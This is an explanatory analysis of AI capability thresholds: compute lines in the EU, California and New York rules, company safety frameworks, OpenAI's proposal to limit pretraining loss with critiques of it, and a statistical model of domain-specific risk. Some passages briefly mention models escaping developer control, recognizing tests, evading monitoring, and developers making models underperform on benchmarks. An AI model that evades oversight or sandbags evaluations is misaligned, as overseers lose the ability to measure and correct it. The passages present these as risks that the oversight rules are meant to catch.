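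The presumption works in one direction only. A provider above the line can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the line. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider when it does so:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost or energy use
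- what kinds of input and output the model handles, including biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Either a composite score or a single biology test could count as evidence under the annex's item on benchmarks. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so the Commission could designate a model for one exceptional strength even if its general capabilities were unremarkable. It is less clear whether that model would meet the definition of high-impact capabilities, because the definition refers to the most advanced models and doesn't mention domains.

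The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025 as a voluntary way to comply, names four risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model should assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Each provider then sets its own levels of acceptable risk in each area, so European law uses compute to select models but leaves the domain thresholds largely to the companies.

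### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar structure. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

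A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The framework must explain the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Qualifying incidents include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control.

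New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's 2025 bill used computing costs to identify large developers, but later amendments brought it close to California's tests of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Test | Main consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
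| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation and security |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publication and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publication and incident reports |
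| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological-sequence data | Reports to the federal government |

The revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, on the assumption that few of them can afford to build the most capable models. It does not measure how dangerous a model is. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. That explains why the state laws contain so few capability thresholds of their own and instead require companies to write thresholds down and follow them.

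### The federal government and an early line for biology

The oldest threshold in the table, set by President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, made an exception for one domain. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins.

This was a domain-specific threshold based on training data, with no test of what the model could do. It made sense for specialized systems, which can be powerful in biology with little compute. But it covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. If a general model was trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and 1% of them went to biological sequences, its biological training would have used eight times the lower limit, yet its developer would not have had to report it. President Trump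 revoked the order in January 2025.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell how much officials rely on compute, benchmark scores or their own tests.

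A separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, concerns oversight inside the companies. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), it advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's own, which include giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler made the fullest early case for compute thresholds. Their main reason was that compute predicts capability. Research on scaling laws had found that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to do better on other tasks.

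The other reasons for basing thresholds on training compute are practical. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can run benchmarks only once a model exists. Calculating compute takes little work, and a company that rents out chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

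Heim and Koessler described compute as a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and wanted it to serve only as an "initial filter." They proposed that models above the compute threshold go through evaluations and risk assessments, which would determine the safeguards. They accepted precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as developers could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

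The second step adds its own error. Suppose compute correlates .8 with general capability, general capability correlates .8 with skill in biology, and compute is related to biology skill only through general capability. Compute then correlates .8 × .8 = .64 with biology skill and accounts for 41% of the variance in it, while a composite score would account for 64%. Even if capabilities do not differentiate, a compute threshold is a worse guide to a single domain than a good composite score.

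Compute has the advantage of being available early. Heim and Koessler considered model evaluations and risk estimates better indicators of danger, but too slow and difficult for an initial filter. They also suggested combining measures, for example by supplementing compute with evaluations to catch the most capable models and user numbers to catch the most widely used ones. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act allows for both additions.

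### What has weakened the case

Hooker (2024) questioned compute as a proxy for risk and argued that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler cite this criticism and reply that the relation between compute and risk might shift gradually, which would leave time to update the thresholds.

The shift has been large. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and considers compute an insufficient indicator of capability. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, so counting more of the training process wouldn't put these models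 above 10²⁶.

Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations isn't a frontier model. A company that has trained one larger model is still covered, but it doesn't have to give the state a release report on its smaller models, or an incident report if one of them causes harm. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on the 10²⁶ line alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules.

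Anthropic supported 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed SB 53. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵, according to IT之家, which would match the European presumption. McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. That makes the recommendation more credible, although Anthropic doesn't know how much compute its competitors use.

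Some of the strongest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10²⁶. On those guesses, the American threshold would still barely cover the strongest models, but further efficiency gains would soon allow equally capable models to fall below it.

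A fixed compute threshold can quickly become outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. To keep covering equally capable models, a regulator would have to lower the threshold by two-thirds each year, and the number of companies above it would keep growing. Heim and Koessler recognized this problem but also gave reasons to raise the threshold, such as evidence that the models just above it pose little risk.

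A threshold that counts only pretraining compute can also miss later improvements. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. By those estimates, a model pretrained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations could, once improved, perform like an unimproved model pretrained with 10²⁶.

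More recent figures support this. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. A threshold on pretraining alone would have treated the two models as nearly equal. California and the EU also count compute used in later training, and a recital of the EU Act mentions compute for generating synthetic data. These broader counts are more complete but harder to check, especially when one company fine-tunes another's model.

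Outside verification also gets harder. backslashN worries that international agreements rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, while unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already.

Compute still distinguishes frontier models from the thousands of small models that nobody needs to examine, but it has become much worse at distinguishing strong models from each other. Low compute is now weak evidence that a model is safe.

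### What the company frameworks cover

Companies start from dangerous abilities instead, and add protections if a model has one or might have one.

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The dates matter because companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026 and still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

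| Domain | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons; a further line for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones | "High" if it helps novices create known threats; "Critical" if it helps experts develop highly dangerous new ones | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional harm |
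| Cyber | No threshold | "High" if it automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets; "Critical" if it can attack many hardened systems without human help | Gives enough help with major attacks to cause severe additional harm |
| AI research | Can replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles, probably because of automation | "High" if it is worth a strong mid-career engineer to every researcher; "Critical" if it can fully automate the research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI |

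None of these thresholds is a compute figure or a benchmark score, and words such as "significantly" and "severe" leave a lot to the company's judgment. Anthropic is more specific about its higher biology threshold. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs that, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon involved must be able to cause a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19.

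Anthropic and Google DeepMind also cover AI systems that might undermine human control, and Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation. The most surprising gap is Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold, because Claude Mythos Preview was far ahead of the cyber trend. A model could become much better at hacking without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's table, though the company can still analyze cyber risks in its reports.

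The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's thresholds, the company reviews the case for its safety before release and adds security against theft.

Anthropic's basic biology threshold calls for filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who is exempt from them, continued testing for ways around them, and security against theft. For new kinds of weapon, the company plans protections that are at least as strong and cover more uses. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers, but says it cannot commit to those recommendations alone. Earlier versions of its framework made stricter commitments. GovAI reports that Anthropic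 originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

### General scores as a first screen

Full tests for dangerous abilities are expensive, so companies use cheaper ones to decide which models need them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds of test, which a company can run in order:

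- A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe. If the new model is weaker across the board, testing can usually stop there.
- A bottleneck assessment checks for a specific skill that experts think is holding attackers back. In biology, this might be whether a model can guide a beginner through laboratory procedures.
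- A threat simulation has people work through a large part of a realistic but harmless version of the task, some with the model and some without it, and measures how much the model helps.

The relative assessment relies on the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different ability tests to correlate positively. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader abilities, so that developers can draw conclusions about high-risk domains "without testing exhaustively in those areas." These benchmarks include tests of general knowledge, biology and programming. Developers can also measure how well a model predicts scientific text during training.

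Differentiation matters even to a company with no general threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recognizes that two models can do equally well on general tests even when one has improved in a narrow domain. It adds that a new ability useful for laboratory work, such as handling a new kind of input, could justify a thorough assessment even if the model is below the frontier overall.

Anthropic's policy also has a general trigger, which requires the company to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analyzed. The policy doesn't define that phrase with an index or a set number of points. The safeguards still depend on the domain thresholds.

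### An overall index inside a domain threshold

Anthropic uses an overall index most directly in its threshold for AI research. According to an unofficial summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company introduced this method, which combines internal and external benchmarks, in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview.

A developer can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which must meet four conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect aggregate capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automated research, and not just more staff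 or chips, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues.

In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, which together is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling the rate means making two years of this progress in one year, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). An index that normally rises by 14 points a year would rise by 28.

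Unusually, this threshold depends on how fast the company's best scores rise, not on whether a model reaches a particular score. For this to work, equal gains on the index must represent equal gains in capability, and Lewis doubts that any such index can meet that condition. A composite score also can't show why progress sped up, so Anthropic needs other evidence for the part of the threshold about automation.

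In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that risks from automated research were low, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

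By August the dispute was about a very small difference. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97. If progress is normally 14 points a year, the gap between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year, which is smaller than the average shift when Epoch AI changed its statistical method. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

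The answer also depends on which models go into the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The uncertainty range is roughly 1.3 to 3, so the speed-up could be modest or well past the threshold. Mowshowitz says one could argue from public models alone that capabilities jumped once, when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace.

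On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

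A company that relies on expectations can respond earlier than one that waits for an index to show two years' progress in one year, because an index rises only after the research behind the new models is finished. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment covered forecasts for future models, and that the filing doesn't say which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

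Meeting the threshold has consequences under Anthropic's policy. The company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, run ambitious security projects, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version of any risk report it redacts heavily. If it clearly has a highly capable model that no competitor will soon match, it has committed to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

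## Proposals to limit AI development by one measure

Anthropic's threshold for AI research binds only Anthropic. An industry-wide limit would have to use a measure that every company can use, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested pretraining loss. On 22 November, Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models, which AI companies normally keep secret. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and an argument that much of what makes a model capable doesn't show up in its loss.

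### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time. To measure its loss, researchers show it text it hasn't seen before and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. If a model assigns three successive tokens probabilities of .9, .5 and .1, the negative logarithms are .11, .69 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.03. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

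A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program can give short codes to tokens to which the model assigns a high probability. OpenAI measured how well its models predict code from its own codebase. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column, calculated from these losses assuming natural logarithms, shows the probability that would produce the same loss if the model assigned it to every correct token.

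| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about .99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about .91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about .76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about .68 to .70 | 50–51% |

The differences look small, but a loss of .76 instead of .99 means that the same code compresses to a file 23% smaller.

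Lower loss usually comes with better answers, but *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of .6 every time, so it is always right, but its loss is .51 because it is never confident. The second gives the right answer a probability of .99 on nine questions out of ten and .4 on the tenth. It gets the tenth question wrong, but its loss is only .10.

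### Pachocki's case for common limits

Pachocki argues that AI developers use many techniques, but mostly to harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge amount of text. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, then loss, which measures prediction error, can serve as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Loss also works as a measure no matter how much of the research AI is doing.

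Loss has an advantage over training compute, the measure most laws use. A company that finds a more efficient way to train can build a stronger model with the same compute, and the improvement shows up in the loss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

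Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress to expect further transformative abilities at a loss of about .68 to .70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects that by then the main methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well and models will be better at recognizing tests. He therefore proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements." Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and would then move on to the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

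Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki himself named:

- Different companies' losses are hard to compare.
- A loss figure is detached from the kind of evaluation that tells developers what to do. A biology test can show that a model needs a filter for dangerous requests, but a loss of .72 can't.
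- Loss doesn't count improvements made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so the floor is above zero.

The second difficulty also weakens the case for the .68–.70 window. Loss is useful as a warning of unknown abilities only if someone can predict roughly the loss at which they will appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. One model that did remarkable mathematics at .76 is not much to extrapolate from, so the window is better read as a reason for caution than as a forecast.

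### How fast the loss is falling

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published its analysis of the data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about .022 a year before that date and by about .156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR also gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

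A developer would get from .76 to Pachocki's window in five to six months at the faster rate, or in about three years at the slower rate.

The slower rate is an average of very uneven progress. Loss fell by about .08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, as much as it would in three and a half years at .022 a year. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and had nearly the same loss. In those years, OpenAI made most of its progress after pretraining, by training models to reason at length.

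This pattern suggests an ordinary explanation for the break, which gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR should have included. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model released around March 2026 then combined two years of research, and OpenAI could quickly train larger models because it had spare chips. gw doesn't claim this definitely happened, only that other explanations, such as AI speeding up AI research, have to account for the break better than this one does. If gw is right, part of the recent fall comes from a company catching up, and the fall should slow once the backlog is gone.

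Anthropic's curve fits gw's account reasonably well. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had already been falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says the amount of held-out text is small.

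### Why companies' figures don't line up

Models divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. A naive comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit.

Suppose two models predict the same program equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 900 for both. If one company's tokenizer cuts the program into 1,000 tokens, the loss is .90. If the other's cuts it into 1,250, the loss is .72, and that model appears to be almost in Pachocki's window.

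Three OpenAI researchers replied that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this isn't hard. They are right that the adjustment is easy, since one can divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. But Davidmanheim's complaint was partly that a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

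The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for the change. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually encodes the same text in fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token, so uncorrected figures would understate the progress between those two models.

A common unit doesn't help if each company tests its models on different text. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves can be compared. Even that comparison is loose, because the same improvement in a model can lower its loss by different amounts on different code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one dataset to test every company's models. The dataset would have to stay secret so that developers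 couldn't train on it.

### Whether a limit on loss would slow development

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, analyzed a simple version of the proposal, in which no company trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would help, but less than other ways of slowing development.

Larsen and colleagues worry most about what happens during the pause. Researchers can keep finding better training methods even if nobody may use them on a large model. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a company that has waited a year can make a threefold jump as soon as the limit is lifted or the company decides to break it. Someone could also leak or steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and point out that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates one. An overhang makes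 a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. They would favor the proposal much more if it also restricted the buildup of unused methods.

Companies might also game a limit on loss. They usually want good benchmark results, but a company close to the limit would want its model to appear to predict text badly. Larsen and colleagues think dealing with this would require outside auditors with strong technical skills. In some cases, it might be unclear whether a change to training counted as cheating. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible measures, except when a company deliberately sabotages its result.

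Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, made a more basic criticism. He doesn't think anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and he doubts anyone soon will. Pachocki's proposal depends on such evidence, because each limit ends when developers reach a milestone. A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring would be useful, but someone would still have to decide whether it worked on models stronger than any that existed when its designers tested it, and Pachocki doesn't say who. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power companies use, or make them wait before deploying new models.

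Some of this criticism applies to any limit on capabilities. The problem specific to loss is that it doesn't measure what a model gains from training after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models could already become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. Those models could then build smarter systems despite the limit. Larsen and colleagues see this as a reason to add more limits, not to reject the one on loss, and expect a first standard to make others easier to agree on.

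### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Like Pachocki, he was concerned with pacing, especially with preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. He raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both oaoage and 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, give the scores for four models:

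| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about .904 | 127 |
| o1 | about .904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about .902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about .876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the AECI. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses, with a ten-point gap. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, while a rule against models scoring above 140 on the AECI would have blocked o3 and allowed GPT-4.5.

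On the public index, 15.5 points is a little over a year of progress at the recent pace. That is only a rough guide to the AECI, which is based mostly on Anthropic's private benchmarks. The reference page *Epoch AI* says AECI scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can easily make its loss look worse. According to oaoage, it can do this by changing how it trains a model or formats the test, and 凤凰网 adds that the model need not become weaker. A developer could similarly lower its score on a capability index by making a model underperform on benchmarks. But outsiders can test a finished model that is on sale, while normally only the developer has access to the pretrained version.

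The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

This last objection is the most serious disagreement with the AI Futures Project. Larsen and colleagues argue that a limit which ignores later training is incomplete but better than nothing. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make AI more dangerous by moving effort from a safer kind of training to a riskier one. oaoage says Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, repeats the concern and says that the share of development work done by AI, and people's ability to monitor these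 systems, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

Kaplan proposed tracking three things in addition to loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measures could support Amodei's proposal for a waiting period after a company finishes training a much stronger model. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers' efforts.

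The two chief scientists disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for "other measurements" from the start and acknowledged that loss does not reflect later training. Kaplan suggested some of those measurements. Neither has said what value of any measure should halt development, although Pachocki's window comes closest.

### Two general measures that disagree

The four OpenAI models are a small and unusual group, with losses that span only .028, about an eighth of the distance from GPT-3.5 to the model at .76. This narrow range alone would make loss and the AECI agree less closely among these models than over the whole history of language models. The two measures can move together when loss changes a lot. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than earlier models and also scored well above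 Fable 5.2 on the index.

Long-run agreement between loss and the AECI doesn't help a regulator much, because a limit has to separate models that are close together, and the two measures rank those models differently.

The trends also differ. Capabilities began to improve faster in late 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly moving. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, models started to write out their reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models used more computing power to answer each question. In early 2026, OpenAI's loss started falling much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, shows a break at that time.

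METR offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a note that had less review than its full reports. It thinks models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, such as those used for reasoning. Improvements in using tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. According to METR, the balance between these two factors has shifted over time in OpenAI's models, and both composite scores let models use output tokens flexibly.

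On that account, GPT-4o and o1 are about equally good predictors, but o1 makes better use of its tokens. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which reasons at length before answering, differ mainly in prediction. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scores ten points higher on the index, so loss gives some indication of capability when later training is similar.

None of this shows that abilities in different domains become less correlated among strong models. If reinforcement learning had raised o1's scores in law, biology, programming and every other subject by the same amount, its loss would still match GPT-4o's, its AECI score would still be 15.5 points higher, and the correlations between subjects would be just as strong. Loss and the AECI both measure general capability, but at different stages of training and with different methods, so they can rank models differently even if no model has become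 more specialized.

Kaplan's figures contain no domain scores, which any test for differentiation would need, and the four models are well behind the current frontier.

Reinforcement learning might still make abilities more uneven. WeirdML was the only metric on which Epoch AI found no acceleration in progress. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers haven't aimed recent reinforcement learning at that setting. If so, recent gains are partly specific to what developers train for. But this is a single benchmark, and unevenness that all models share wouldn't weaken the correlations between benchmarks.

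Tracking loss and an overall index together would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. Tracking both might still miss a model with one exceptional strength, because both numbers average over many subjects. Kaplan's other two measures cover evasion of monitoring and the speed of AI research, which suits his aim of preventing self-improvement without oversight. None of his measures alone would show that a model had become unusually good at biology or hacking.

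## When one threshold is enough and when domains need their own

A rough calculation shows how often a general threshold would miss a model that is unusually good at biology. Suppose that overall capability and biology ability each follow a bell curve across models, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is ρ. A regulator sets the overall threshold at 1, and a model is dangerous if its biology ability exceeds 1.

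Models with the same overall score C have an average biology ability of ρC. Their abilities vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), which is the residual spread. The chance that one of these models is over the biology threshold is

1 − Φ((1 − ρC) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a bell curve below x. For a model of average overall capability, C is 0. If ρ is .9, the residual spread is .44, so the biology threshold is 1/.44, or about 2.3, residual spreads away. Only about 1% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

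| Correlation | Residual spread | Chance that an average model is dangerous | Dangerous models missed, overall threshold at 1 | Dangerous models missed, overall threshold at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .90 | .44 | 1% | 27% | Under 1% |
| .68 | .73 | 9% | 49% | 9% |
| .50 | .87 | 12% | 61% | 20% |

These figures are illustrative and don't estimate the risk from real models. The .68 is Epoch AI's median rank correlation between benchmarks in different categories, and a composite score should track a domain more closely than that. When Zhu predicted a model's scores on benchmarks of economic work from its average on the other benchmarks, the typical error was .47 standard deviations. If the error were the same for biology, an average model would have about a 1.7% chance of being dangerous.

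The risk grows with the number of domains. If three domains have unrelated residuals, an average model has a 3% chance of being dangerous in at least one of them at a correlation of .90, 24% at .68 and 33% at .50.

The fourth column shows that even at a correlation of .90, more than a quarter of the models with dangerous biology ability fall below the overall threshold. About four-fifths of those models miss it by less than half a standard deviation. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 would therefore reduce the misses from 27% to about 6%, but it would also raise the share of all models above the threshold from 16% to 31%. That may be acceptable if models above the threshold are tested, but it is harder to justify if they are restricted.

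### The spread near the threshold

The miss rate depends on the residual spread among models near the threshold, which a correlation measures only indirectly. Suppose each extra unit of overall capability adds .9 units of biology ability on average, with a residual spread of .44. The correlation across all models is then .90. If overall scores vary only a quarter as much among frontier models, that narrower range alone lowers the correlation in that group to .46. But a model with an overall score of 0 still has a 1% chance of being over the biology threshold, because the residual spread is the same.

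A researcher who put .46 into the formula would get 13%, but that is the chance of being one standard deviation above average within the frontier group. Biology scores vary so little in that group that one standard deviation is only about half a unit on the original scale.

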